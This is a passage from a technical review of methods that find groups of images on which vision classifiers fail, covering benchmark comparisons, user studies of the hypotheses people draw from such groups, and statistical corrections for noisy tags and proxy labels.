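Methods found a smaller share of the failing slices and returned more false groups when a classifier had two or three failures instead of one. A benchmark with one failure per classifier therefore makes discovery look easier than it is for a system with several. Plumb and colleagues cite studies in which repairing one failure often made others worse, so missing one can have consequences.

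Narrow slices were also harder to find. In the drawings, each additional property halves the size of a slice, so a slice defined by seven properties is a quarter the size of one defined by five. Discovery rates fell as the number of properties increased, except for Spotlight's.

On COCO, 54% of the slices learned by classifiers with one planted slice were narrow, compared with 40% for classifiers with three. To separate the effects of number and breadth, Plumb and colleagues trained more sets of classifiers in which only one of the two varied, and both effects remained. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a classifier had one broad failure, but PlaneSpot did better when there were several. The best method therefore depends on how many failures the classifier has, which a developer does not know beforehand.

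The type of property mattered too. Every method was less likely to find a slice defined by whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the image. A driving system might fail in a similar way, by missing pedestrians near the edge of the picture.

#### Merged and incomplete groups

Merging two failures lowers both scores. Suppose a method puts two failing slices of 50 images each into one group. Each slice makes up only half of the group, so at the 80% threshold the group matches neither. This counts as two missed slices and a false discovery, even though every image in the group comes from a real failure. At the 50% threshold used for COCO, the same group would count as finding both slices.

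Some of the other misses were only partial. In the slices that Spotlight missed on the drawings, an average of 46% of the images were in groups that belonged to the right slice. The average was 38% for Domino. It was zero for PlaneSpot, mostly because of merging. A developer who looked through Spotlight's or Domino's groups might still have recognised some of these failures, so the discovery rate probably understates how useful those two methods are.

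#### Settings chosen with the answers

Plumb and colleagues chose each method's settings on the 20 tuning sets, whose failures they knew. A developer with an ordinary classifier cannot do this. The choice also made a large difference for Barlow, which found 7% of the slices when its decision tree had a maximum depth of three and 48% when the maximum was eleven.

Even settings chosen in this way did worse on new classifiers of the same type. PlaneSpot's discovery rate fell from 0.95 on the 20 tuning classifiers to 0.88 on the 100 others, Spotlight's from 0.88 to 0.79, and Domino's from 0.72 to 0.64. Twenty classifiers are a small sample, so chance may explain some of the decline. Photographs differ far more from the tuning images than the new drawings did.

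#### Planted failures may be unlike natural ones

Developers rarely mislabel every training image of a slice, so Plumb and colleagues tried more realistic ways to create failures on 50 sets of drawings. When they mislabelled half of the images in each slice, the classifier learned all the intended failures in 36 sets. With 30% mislabelled, it did so in only five. When they removed the slices from the training data, the classifier still handled them well in every set.

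They therefore returned to mislabelling everything, which always worked. They acknowledge, however, that natural failures may behave differently. A slice on which the classifier is almost always wrong should be much easier to detect than one on which it is right 70% of the time instead of 90%. The drawings can show what makes discovery harder, but discovery rates measured on them are poor estimates of the rates for a real system.

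### Newer methods on the same benchmarks

InfEmbed, which clusters images by the influence of the training data, did better than Domino on Domino's own benchmark. Wang and colleagues compared the two on photographs, medical images and EEGs, with three causes of failure for each, and InfEmbed had the higher precision at 10 in eight of the nine comparisons. On photographs, InfEmbed scored 0.65 to Domino's 0.40 for rare slices, 0.55 to 0.45 for correlation slices, and 0.67 to 0.60 for wrong labels. Domino did better only on EEGs with wrong labels, where it scored 0.90 to InfEmbed's 0.81.

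Wang and colleagues also repeated SpotCheck with a subset of its properties. InfEmbed's discovery rate was 0.91 and PlaneSpot's 0.85, a gap smaller than the reported uncertainty of InfEmbed's rate (0.09). InfEmbed's false discovery rate was 0.15, about twice PlaneSpot's 0.07. The discovery rates for Barlow, Spotlight and Domino are identical to those in the original study, so it is unclear whether all five methods were tested on the same images.

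In a 2026 comparison, Yu and colleagues tested MCSD, their method for finding compact slices, on 886 publicly available models from Domino's benchmark, now called dcbench. The table gives precision at 10.

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare slice | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Spotlight | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

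PlaneSpot, the best of the four original methods on SpotCheck, came last here. This may be partly because it normally uses the classifier's own embedding, which does worse than CLIP's, though the gap is smallest for misleading correlations. PlaneSpot trailed Domino by 10 points on correlation slices and by 34 points on rare slices, which fits this explanation.

Scoring only the ten top-ranked images also makes the groups look cleaner than they are. MCSD's result for wrong labels fell from 0.61 to 0.38 when Yu and colleagues scored the whole ranking with average precision.

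These figures do not show whether MCSD or InfEmbed is better. For photographs, Domino's precision on rare slices is 0.40 in one study and 0.53 in the other, so the two sets of models were probably not equally difficult.

The image classifiers in all these benchmarks are small and old by current standards. SpotCheck and the 2026 comparison both used ResNet-18, a design from the mid-2010s. A stronger classifier makes fewer errors, which could give a discovery method fewer examples of each failure, but these studies did not test that. The slices in GH-ESD's dataset come from the errors of real detectors, which takes much more annotation work.

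### When nobody has planted the failure

Yu and colleagues criticise benchmarks that depend on recorded attributes or subcategories. Such records are expensive, and a method gets no credit for finding a failure outside them. Their own measure, compactness, ranked the four methods in nearly the same order as precision did.

The difficulty is clearest in an experiment without planted failures. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested a vision transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet. It correctly recognised a person in 94.4% of CelebA's 202,599 portraits.

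The researchers used CelebA's human labels to search for single attributes and pairs of attributes with high error. All five of the worst slices involved hats, probably because the classifier often treated the hat as the main object and answered "artifact". The classifier was wrong on 69% of women in hats and on 44% of people in hats who were not bald, the largest of the five slices.

They then compared these slices with the top group from Domino, from Spotlight and from SVM FD, Jain and colleagues' method for finding a direction of failure in CLIP's embedding space. They measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no images.

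| Method | Images in top group | Error rate | Overlap with each of the five worst slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13–0.24 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31–0.32 |
| SVM FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11–0.16 |

The low overlap could mean that the methods missed the worst failures. Domino's group contained 64% of all the classifier's errors, and a single property is unlikely to explain so many. Domino's descriptions were too general to help. The researchers looked at samples from the three groups and found it hard to say what distinguished any of them from the other portraits.

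The methods may also have found failures that the attribute list does not cover, such as an unusual pose or an object in front of the face. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that a developer cannot act on a group without a clear description. Their comparison also favours their own approach, which searches only the listed attributes. The comparison includes only one group per method, although a developer would normally look at several.

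For Spotlight, the sizes of the sets suggest that neither explanation is quite right. Its group of 4,050 images has an overlap of 0.31 with the slice of 9,795 people in hats who were not bald, so the two sets share about 3,280 images. That is about 81% of Spotlight's group, enough for the group to belong to the slice under SpotCheck's definition. The overlap is low because the group contains only a third of the slice, mostly images the classifier got wrong. Spotlight had largely found the problem with hats, but it provides no descriptions, so a person would have had to notice the hats.

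The same calculation gives about 65% for SVM FD, whose description did mention hats, and about 36% for Domino, so most of Domino's group must have come from outside this slice. To find out whether those portraits share some other property, people would have to label them for attributes not on the list, and label a sample of correctly recognised portraits for comparison.

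## Do people draw correct conclusions from these groups, and does their guidance help?

In tests against known failures, a program compares the groups with the right answer, so these tests cannot show whether a person would notice the hats in Spotlight's group of celebrity portraits. For *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups to people, asked them to describe each failure in words, and checked whether the descriptions were true.

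### From 60 groups to 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs, without planting any failures. They chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, they took the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and, for comparison, four random samples of photographs in which the model had missed the object.

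The 15 participants were computer science students who had studied or worked with machine learning. Each saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which source each group came from. The screen showed the top 20 images in the group, with the errors outlined in red, and the model's accuracy on them. The participant wrote one hypothesis describing the kind of image on which the model does worse, selected the images that fitted it, and rated how hard it was to write. Three people did this for each of the 60 groups, which produced 180 hypotheses.

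The researchers checked each hypothesis as follows:

1. CLIP ranked the test images of the object by their similarity to the description.
2. The researchers looked through up to 80 of the highest-ranked images and kept the first 40 that really matched. They followed a written guide and did not know which method had produced the group.
3. They compared the model's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on the 100 images that CLIP placed closest to the plain name of the object, such as "a photo of broccoli".
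4. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on the matching images.

The researchers excluded 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching images. Of the remaining 136, 70 (51%) were correct. The share of correct hypotheses was 35% for the random samples, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's advantage over the random samples was statistically significant.

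People who saw unsorted errors formed a correct hypothesis about a third of the time. Some weaknesses are probably easy to guess, just as a language model could predict many detector failures from a description of the task.

The exact percentages depend on the comparison in step 3. CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views, which are easy to recognise. The model found the broccoli in 88% of CLIP's 100 typical photographs but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. A description on which it was 65% accurate would thus count as a failure, although the model does better there than on broccoli in general. Johnson and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because CLIP also chose the matching images and probably favoured easy ones there too. They also tried two alternatives:

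| How the researchers checked the hypotheses | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images against CLIP's 100 typical images | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Matching images against all images of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Images that fit the description better than the plain name, against all images of the object | 48% | 67% | 89% |

The three sources rank in the same order each time, and Domino's lead over the random samples is always significant. But these results don't show how often a person reading Domino's groups draws the right conclusion.

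### Why a coherent group can mislead

Participants found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random samples. Their descriptions of these groups also fitted more of the images, about 13 out of 20 compared with 9 for the random samples. People may naturally trust a hypothesis more if it fits nearly every image in the group, and earlier researchers often judged discovery methods this way.

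In this study, however, the number of images that fitted a hypothesis was almost unrelated to whether the hypothesis was correct. The rank correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

In the earlier example of zebras with people, the model is right on 90 of 100 photographs, but the reader sees only the 10 errors. Two different fractions are involved:

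share of the group that fits the description = 10 ÷ 10 = 100%

error rate on all images that fit the description = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%

A group's coherence depends on what fraction of its images show people, but the hypothesis is about how often the model fails on zebra photographs with people. If it gets 10 of 100 such photographs wrong, and also gets 10% of its other zebra photographs wrong, people make no difference. The group leaves out the 90 successes that would show this.

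This is a selection effect, and it did not surprise Johnson and colleagues. Discovery methods look for groups with many errors, so they tend to pick out the images of a kind that the model handles worst, even when it handles the rest well. A method that returned a more representative sample of each kind would mislead people less, but its groups would have lower error rates and look less impressive.

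The effect is most harmful when nobody checks the hypothesis. In *VibE*, Yuan, Miao and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven engineers who work on vision systems at a technology company. The engineers seldom tested their explanations of errors before changing the model or requesting more data, partly because they lacked suitable tools. One engineer working on face reconstruction described spending one to two hours manually picking out images with particular facial features.

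### Three readers, several descriptions

All three readers gave the same description for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For example, all three described one PlaneSpot group as broccoli on pizza. Two readers agreed on another 45% of the groups, and all three gave different descriptions for the remaining 30%.

Even the 25% is a generous count, because Johnson and colleagues accepted two descriptions as a match if either of two annotators judged that they meant the same thing. The annotators disagreed about 22 of the 48 accepted pairs.

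Different descriptions of a group can all be true, since a model may do badly both on broccoli in the background and on broccoli under cheese. A developer who asks only one person will hear only one of them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several candidate descriptions for each group. The team would still have to test them, because its members could agree on a description that is wrong.

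### How far the study can be generalised

All the participants were students looking at everyday photographs. A radiologist who knows what a chest drain is for might interpret a group of X-rays better than a student interprets a group of ski photos. The study used a small model and only one dataset. Participants had to give a single description of each group after seeing just 20 images, and several wrote that they wanted to see more.

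The statistical test treated the hypotheses as independent, although three came from each group and up to 12 from each person, so it overstates how certain the results are. With as few as 15 matching images, chance can shift the measured accuracy by 20 points, so some hypotheses probably fell on the wrong side of the threshold. The 44 hypotheses left out may include those about the rarest kinds of image, which are often the ones developers most need to know about.

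The selection effect does not depend on these details, because it follows from how the methods choose images. The study is much weaker evidence for the size of Domino's advantage.

### Searching and checking at the same time

One participant wrote that it would have helped to retrieve other images and see how well the description held up. AdaVision, a tool from Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, works in this way. It starts with a person's description instead of a finished group:

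1. The user describes a kind of image, such as "stop sign".
2. CLIP retrieves matching pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion web images with captions, and the system under test processes them.
3. The user marks a few of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.
4. The program retrieves more images, using both the description and the images already marked. The user can make the description more specific, for example "stop sign covered in snow", and repeat the process.
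5. When a topic has produced enough failures, the language model GPT-3 suggests others, such as conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see. The user decides which to try.

In step 4, the program chooses up to three earlier images, with the odds weighted heavily toward confident errors. An image's chance of selection is proportional to 1 plus the model's confidence if the model failed on it, and to 1 minus the confidence if it passed. At a confidence of 0.9, a failure is therefore 19 times as likely to be chosen as a success (1.9 versus 0.1). The program blends the chosen images' embeddings with the description's and searches for images near the result. A small classifier, trained in under a second on the user's marks, then moves the likely failures to the top of the list.

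#### What 40 users found

Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested a large ImageNet classifier, ViT-H/14, on bananas and brooms. Another 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a captioning model. Everyone did two rounds of 15 to 20 minutes each, one with the full tool and one with a simpler version that only searched by description.

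Users found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Of the 40 users, 28 found at least one topic that met their task's target of eight or ten failures, compared with 16 using the simpler version. Twelve found two or more such topics with the full tool, while one user did with the simpler version. Users discovered, for example, that the classifier tended to report a microwave when the image showed a kitchen worktop, and that Google's detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

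These counts show that the tool finds failures quickly, but they don't measure how often the system fails on a topic. The tool searches for images similar to earlier failures, so a user who has collected ten failures may be misled by the same selection effect as a reader of Domino's groups.

#### The comparison with Domino

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring failure rates on new images. They took 30 topics from AdaVision, five for each of six objects, and 30 descriptions from each of two versions of Domino. They searched LAION-5B using only the text of each topic or description and labelled the first 50 images that matched, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen.

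| Images retrieved with | Failure rate of ViT-H/14 | Failure rate of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| The plain name of the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino's descriptions (two versions) | 7.3% and 8.6% | 25.5% and 20.4% |
| AdaVision's topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

Models failed about two to three times as often on AdaVision's topics as on Domino's descriptions, and almost four times as often in one comparison. People had chosen the topics to make ViT-H/14 fail, but ResNet-50 also did badly on them.

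The experiment does not show that people are two or three times better than clustering. A program wrote Domino's descriptions, and the researchers discarded many that were nonsense or did not mention the object. A person looking at the same groups might have described them better. Domino also had far fewer images to work with. ImageNet has 50 validation images per category, and the classifier got about 11% wrong in these categories, which left five or six errors per category to group. AdaVision's users could search five billion images. One of the researchers, who knew the tool well, ran the sessions that produced some of the AdaVision topics.

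ViT-H/14 was right more than 70% of the time even on the topics that people had chosen, but the topics were specific enough to guide repairs. Gao and colleagues retrained the classifier on 600 images from these topics, and its accuracy on new images of the same kinds rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Retraining on 600 ordinary pictures of the same objects raised it only to 82.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet as a whole hardly changed in either case.

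A hospital could not use AdaVision in this form, because LAION-5B contains mostly everyday pictures. The hospital would need its own large collection of X-rays and a network trained to search them.

### Showing people the counterexamples

*VLSlice* deals more directly with the images that a reader doesn't see. Slyman, Kahng and Lee, in *VLSlice*, study associations in CLIP instead of wrong answers, for example which people CLIP considers similar to "a photo of a CEO". For each image they calculate

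ΔC = percentile rank for "a photo of a CEO" − percentile rank for "a photo of a person"

A photograph that ranks above 40% of the others for "person" and above 75% for "CEO" has a ΔC of +0.35. The program clusters images mainly by appearance and partly by ΔC, and the user combines clusters into a slice. The program then suggests other clusters that look similar, including some whose average ΔC has the opposite sign.

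These opposite cases can correct a hasty conclusion. In one example, a user has collected images with a positive ΔC that show people in glasses, nearly all of whom look like men. The user might conclude that CLIP associates glasses with CEOs. The program then shows images of women in glasses, which have a negative ΔC, so glasses alone cannot explain the association.

Slyman and colleagues randomly assigned 22 participants to use either VLSlice or a plain list of images sorted by ΔC. Each participant did two 15-minute tasks, one about people and CEOs and the other about houses and "nice" houses. VLSlice users collected about 85 more images per task, and their slices were more coherent. To measure coherence, the researchers inserted up to two unrelated images into a sample from each slice and asked annotators to find them. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of slices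 they made or the number of suitable images they overlooked.

People who used the plain list were too confident in their slices. They rated the coherence at 5.1 out of 7 on average, not far below the 5.6 from VLSlice users, although annotators found the list users' slices much less coherent. Many named a slice "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. One VLSlice user made the same mistake at first, noticed it while exploring other clusters, and then collected women's formal clothing separately.

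Larger and more coherent slices are useful, but Johnson and colleagues' results show that coherence is a poor sign of a correct hypothesis. The VLSlice study did not test whether its users' conclusions about CLIP were true.

### Two tools from 2025

Recent tools add language models that describe the groups, and they let users test their own ideas. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters an object detector's false alarms and misses and writes an explanation for each cluster. Users can also mark an area on a map of the errors or type in a description.

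Six driver-assistance engineers tried VISLIX for 30 minutes after a ten-minute tutorial. One suspected that a car detector had trouble with snow and typed in a query. VISLIX returned five false alarms and eight missed cars, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which imply only three correct detections. Recall for all cars in the test was about 0.78, so snow looks like a serious problem.

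The selection effect can return here because the typed query searches only the errors, and VISLIX adds correct detections only if their embeddings lie close to those errors. Suppose the detector also found 20 cars in snow that look rather different from the ones it missed. Counting them would raise recall from 3 out of 11 to 23 out of 31, or 74%, close to the overall figure. To find such cars, the engineer would have to search the correct detections for snow as well.

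The engineers praised the tool, but the study had no control group, so it is unclear whether the tool helped them reach better conclusions. Two engineers found the explanations superficial, and some explanations were wrong. According to one, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but these objects had more likely hidden part of the dog from view. The engineers did notice mislabelled images, including one in which the detector had found a car that the annotator had missed.

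VibE, the tool that Yuan and colleagues built at Apple after their interviews, examines successes as well as failures from the start. For each group of similar images, GPT-4 compares captions of the ten worst results with captions of the ten best and proposes ten possible causes of the difference. VibE then ranks the causes by how well they separate the two sets. With only 20 images and ten proposals, some causes may rank highly by chance, so the user still has to test them on other images.

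To do this, the user types a suspected cause, such as "people wearing hats", and CLIP retrieves the closest images from the whole dataset, whether or not the system got them right. That avoids the problem with the snow query, but the user should check that the images match the description. When Johnson and colleagues ran ordinary CLIP searches for five descriptions, only 48% of the retrieved images matched.

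### How much time people need

| Study | Participants | Time per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 15 students | 30–55 minutes | 12 hypotheses each |
| Gao and colleagues | 40 people with relevant training | 15–20 minutes per round, in a 60-minute session | 28 people reached the target for at least one topic |
| Slyman and colleagues | 22 people with relevant training | 15 minutes per task, in a session of about an hour | About five slices per task with VLSlice |
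| Yan and colleagues | 6 engineers | 10 minutes of training and 30 of use | Failing slices for two detectors each |

In Johnson and colleagues' study, a participant needed between 2.5 and 4.6 minutes per group, including the introduction. At the measured success rates, one correct hypothesis took about three to six minutes with Domino and seven to thirteen with random errors. These times do not include checking which hypotheses were correct.

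Checking a hypothesis about a group takes about as long as reading the group. At the speeds given earlier for yes-or-no questions, looking through 80 retrieved images for one property takes 1.7 to 4.6 minutes, if the task labels already exist. A developer who reads 20 groups and checks one hypothesis for each would need about one and a half to three hours. Labelling nine properties of 10,000 photographs would take far longer, 32 to 87 hours by the earlier estimate, but it would also cover photographs that no discovery method had put in a group.

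## How can a few exact labels correct many cheap ones?

A hypothesis such as "the detector misses people in reflective clothing" still has to be measured. The number of images this takes depends on the error rate p and on the margin m, the distance from the estimate to either end of its 95% interval:

number of slice images = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Estimating an error rate of 30% with a margin of 10 percentage points takes 3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.01, or about 81 images. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the number to 323.

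### Finding the images

If 1% of images belong to the slice, a developer who labels images at random has to check about 8,100 to find 81 that belong. If half the results of a retrieval tool such as a CLIP search belong to the slice, the developer has to check only 162. At the speeds given earlier for yes-or-no questions, checking the random images takes three to eight hours, and checking the retrieved ones takes less than ten minutes.

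But the retrieved images may not be typical of the slice. Suppose 100,000 photographs include 1,000 of people in reflective clothing. In 750 of them the clothing is easy to see, and the detector misses 20% of the people. In the other 250 the person is small or partly hidden, and the detector misses 60%. The error rate for the whole slice is 30%. If the search returns only the clear cases, 81 labels will give an estimate of about 20%, with an interval from 11% to 29%. More labels from the same search would narrow the interval but leave the estimate near 20%.

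The broccoli photographs that CLIP selected in Johnson and colleagues' study were also biased towards easy images. Searching for images similar to earlier failures, as AdaVision does, is likely to have the opposite bias and make the model's performance on the slice look worse than it is.

Labelling some lower-ranked images reduces the bias. Suppose the top 1,500 photographs contain the 750 clear cases, the next 5,000 contain 200 of the difficult ones, and the remaining 93,500 contain the last 50. If the developer labels 162 photographs from the first band and 1,000 from the second, they will find about 81 and 40 people. Each band's error rate then counts in proportion to the number of slice images in that band:

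(750 × 0.20 + 200 × 0.60) ÷ 950 ≈ 28%

This comes close to the true 30% with 1,162 labels instead of 8,100. The last band remains almost unmeasured. A random sample of 1,000 photographs from it would probably show nobody in reflective clothing, which would still be compatible with as many as 280 such people in the band.

### Correcting wrong attribute labels

Retrieval works for one hypothesis at a time. To compare many slices, a developer can let a model tag every image and have people check a small sample of the tags. Gannamaneni and colleagues use CLIP for the tags and a program called SliceLine for the search. SliceLine gives every attribute, and every pair of attributes, a score:

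score = α × (slice error − average error) ÷ average error − (1 − α) × (number of images outside the slice) ÷ (number inside)

With α = 0.95, the first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises small slices. In most of their experiments, a slice counts as weak only if its error rate is at least 1.5 times the average.

Wrong tags usually make a weak slice look better than it is. When the average error rate is 5.6%, a slice needs a rate of about 8.3% to count as weak. Suppose the true rate is 10% for portraits with a hat and 5% for those without. If half of the portraits tagged "hat" show no hat, the tagged group's error rate will average out to 7.5%, and the search will discard it.

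#### Deriving the correction

Let a be the true error rate on images with a hat and b the true rate on images without one. Let p be the share of "hat" tags that are right and q the share of "no hat" tags that are right. If the classifier's errors have nothing to do with the tagging errors, the observed rates are

observed error for "hat" = p × a + (1 − p) × b

observed error for "no hat" = (1 − q) × a + q × b

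These are two equations with two unknowns. Multiplying the first by q and the second by (1 − p), then subtracting, removes b:

a = (q × observed error for "hat" − (1 − p) × observed error for "no hat") ÷ (p + q − 1)

Suppose a is 0.60 and b is 0.05, and 50% of the "hat" tags and 99% of the "no hat" tags are right. The observed rates are 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.325 and 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0555. A developer who trusted the tags would report an error rate of about 33% for people in hats. The correction gives

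(0.99 × 0.325 − 0.50 × 0.0555) ÷ 0.49 = 0.294 ÷ 0.49 = 0.60

The same equations show that the true gap between the two groups equals the observed gap divided by (p + q − 1). If the tags are accurate, this divisor is close to 1 and the correction is small. The divisor is zero if the tags carry no information, and no correction is then possible. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore discard slices whose divisor is close to zero.

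#### Sixty checks per attribute

Estimating p and q requires checking 60 randomly chosen images for each value of an attribute, such as "hat" and "no hat". Nine yes-or-no attributes need 1,080 checks, while labelling the same attributes for all 202,599 portraits in CelebA would take 1.8 million. Pairs of attributes need no further checks, because the method multiplies the shares for the single attributes. This assumes that mistakes about one attribute are unrelated to mistakes about the other.

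Sixty checks leave considerable uncertainty when the tags are poor. If 30 of 60 "hat" tags are right, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. Even if every other number in the example were exact, the corrected error rate could be anywhere from 49% to 79%. The developer could instead measure the classifier's error rate on only the 30 images confirmed to show hats. If that rate were 60%, its interval would run from 42% to 78%, which is not much wider, and the estimate wouldn't depend on any assumption about the images without hats.

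The correction is more useful when the tags are good. If 54 of the 60 tags were right, the corrected range would be 56% to 65%, compared with 47% to 73% for a direct count on the 54 confirmed hats.

#### Results on CelebA

Gannamaneni and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial table of 200,000 rows with nine attributes, in which about 30 of the 162 possible slices were weak. With accurate tags, the search found the same slices with or without the correction. When the tags were poor, the uncorrected search found only a few of the weak slices. Merging its results with those of the corrected search recovered most of them but also added some false ones. The test favored the correction because they had generated the attributes without correlations.

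CelebA is a harder test because the tagging errors come from a real model. Its human labels supplied both the 60 checks per attribute value and the true error rates. The table shows the top seven slices in the merged list. The classifier's average error rate was 5.6%.

| People in hats who are also | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
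| Without a beard | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Not smiling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Young | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Without glasses | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Without a goatee | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Not bald | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The observed rate was too low for all seven slices, by an average of 16 percentage points. The corrected rate was off by an average of 10 points and was too high for six of the seven. For beardless people in hats, the correction moved the estimate from 18 points too low to 18 points too high.

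The correction improved the ranking more clearly than it improved the individual rates. The corrected list includes the six worst slices according to the human labels. Without the correction, the search ranked "hat and pale skin" first, although CLIP recognises pale skin badly. With it, the search discarded that slice as invalid.

Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that, for safety, overestimating an error rate is better than underestimating it. That is reasonable for deciding which slices to examine next, but a developer who needs the error rate itself should label images from the slice.

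#### When the tagging model and the classifier make the same mistakes

The derivation assumes that the classifier does equally well on correctly and incorrectly tagged images of the same kind. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. Their full equation includes terms for the difference, but they leave these out because measuring them takes too much human work.

When the classifier and CLIP make mistakes on the same images, the corrected error rate can be too high. The classifier sometimes answered "pompadour", a hairstyle, instead of "person". Suppose CLIP also mistakes such hairstyles for hats. In the example above, 1,000 of 10,000 portraits have the tag "hat", half of them wrongly, and the classifier fails on 300 of the 500 real hats. If it also fails on 150 of the 500 hairstyles instead of the expected 25, the observed error rate rises from 32.5% to 45%. With the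 total number of errors unchanged, the corrected rate is 87%, although the true rate for hats is still 60%.

They can also hide a failure. In the earlier example of 100 pedestrians in dark clothing, a detector missed 50, and the tagging model overlooked 40 of those 50. Every tag it assigned was right, so p is 1 and the formula leaves the observed error rate at 17%, although the true rate is 50%. Checking more tags would not help, because the tags are correct. People would have to label a random sample of untagged images and record whether the detector failed on them.

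#### Pedestrians in three driving and railway datasets

Gannamaneni and colleagues then applied the method to pedestrians in BDD100K, Cityscapes and RailSem19, a collection of railway scenes. They cropped each pedestrian from the image, discarded the smallest crops and used CLIP to tag the rest by age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. This time, people made the 60 checks for each value.

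The tags varied widely in quality. "Adult" was right at least 95% of the time in all three datasets, but "young" was right only 69%, 56% and 42% of the time. CLIP's "bright clothing" tags were mostly right, but on Cityscapes they covered only 23% of the people who wore it.

| System and dataset | Slice with the highest corrected error | Corrected error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | Partly hidden, not blurry | 22% | 6% |
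| SETR, Cityscapes | Adult, dark skin | 10% | 1.5% |
| Panoptic-FCN, RailSem19 | Young, dark skin | 100% | 64% |

Nobody labelled all the pedestrians, so there are no true rates to compare with these. The first and last rows are doubtful. On BDD100K, all five of the worst slices contain people who are "not blurry", which would mean the detector does worse on sharp images. But only 48% of the "not blurry" tags and 71% of the "blurry" ones were right, so the divisor is 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, and the correction multiplies any observed gap by about five. With 60 checks of each tag, the divisor could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.36. The tags are therefore too unreliable to establish whether the detector really does worse on sharp images.

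On RailSem19, the average error is 64%, and the worst slice is listed as performing 46 points worse. That would make its error rate 110%, which is impossible, so the 100% in the table is probably a capped value. The tags "young" and "dark skin" were right only 42% and 56% of the time in this dataset.

The Cityscapes result has better support. For people with dark skin as a whole, the corrected error rate was 5.9%, about four times the average, and the divisor was 0.50. The result remains a hypothesis until someone labels the pedestrians directly.

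That would not have taken very long. The reported slice sizes imply about 2,240 pedestrians in the BDD100K test, so labelling five attributes for each would take about 11,200 judgements, or 4 to 11 hours at the speeds given earlier. The correction is more useful for a collection as large as CelebA.

### Correcting wrong verdicts

The task labels may also come from a model. In that case, the model gives its own answer for each image, and a program counts an error whenever the tested system disagrees. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the resulting error rate using a random sample that people check as well:

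estimated error rate = proxy error rate on all images + (human error rate − proxy error rate, both on the checked images)

Suppose the proxy finds errors in 12% of 10,000 images. People check another 200 from the same source:

| | Proxy finds an error | Proxy finds no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find an error | 23 | 13 | 36 |
| People find no error | 3 | 161 | 164 |
| Total | 26 | 174 | 200 |

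People find errors in 18% of these images and the proxy flags 13%, so the proxy's rate is 5 points too low. Adding those 5 points to the proxy's 12% rate for the whole collection gives an estimate of 17%.

The estimate is also more precise than the people's 18% alone. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance, the square of its standard error:

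variance = variance of the proxy's verdicts ÷ number of unchecked images + variance of the difference between human and proxy verdicts ÷ number of checked images

A yes-or-no verdict with rate r has variance r × (1 − r), which is 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.106 for the proxy. The difference between human and proxy is zero for most images and plus or minus one for the 8% on which they disagree. Its variance is 0.08 − 0.05² = 0.0775. The total is

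0.106 ÷ 10,000 + 0.0775 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.00040

Without the proxy, the variance would be 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200, or 0.00074, which is 1.85 times the variance with it. People would have to check about 370 images, the effective sample size, to get the same precision without the proxy. The proxy shrinks the margin of error from 5.3 to 3.9 percentage points.

If the proxy and the tested system make the same mistakes, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased. For example, if both misread the same signs, the proxy will miss those errors, but people will find them in the random sample, and the correction will grow. This holds only if the proxy was not trained on the checked images and those images are a random sample of the collection, not a set found with a retrieval tool.

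#### Giving the proxy less weight

A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the proxy's contribution by a weight λ:

estimated error rate = human error rate + λ × (proxy error rate on all images − proxy error rate on the checked images)

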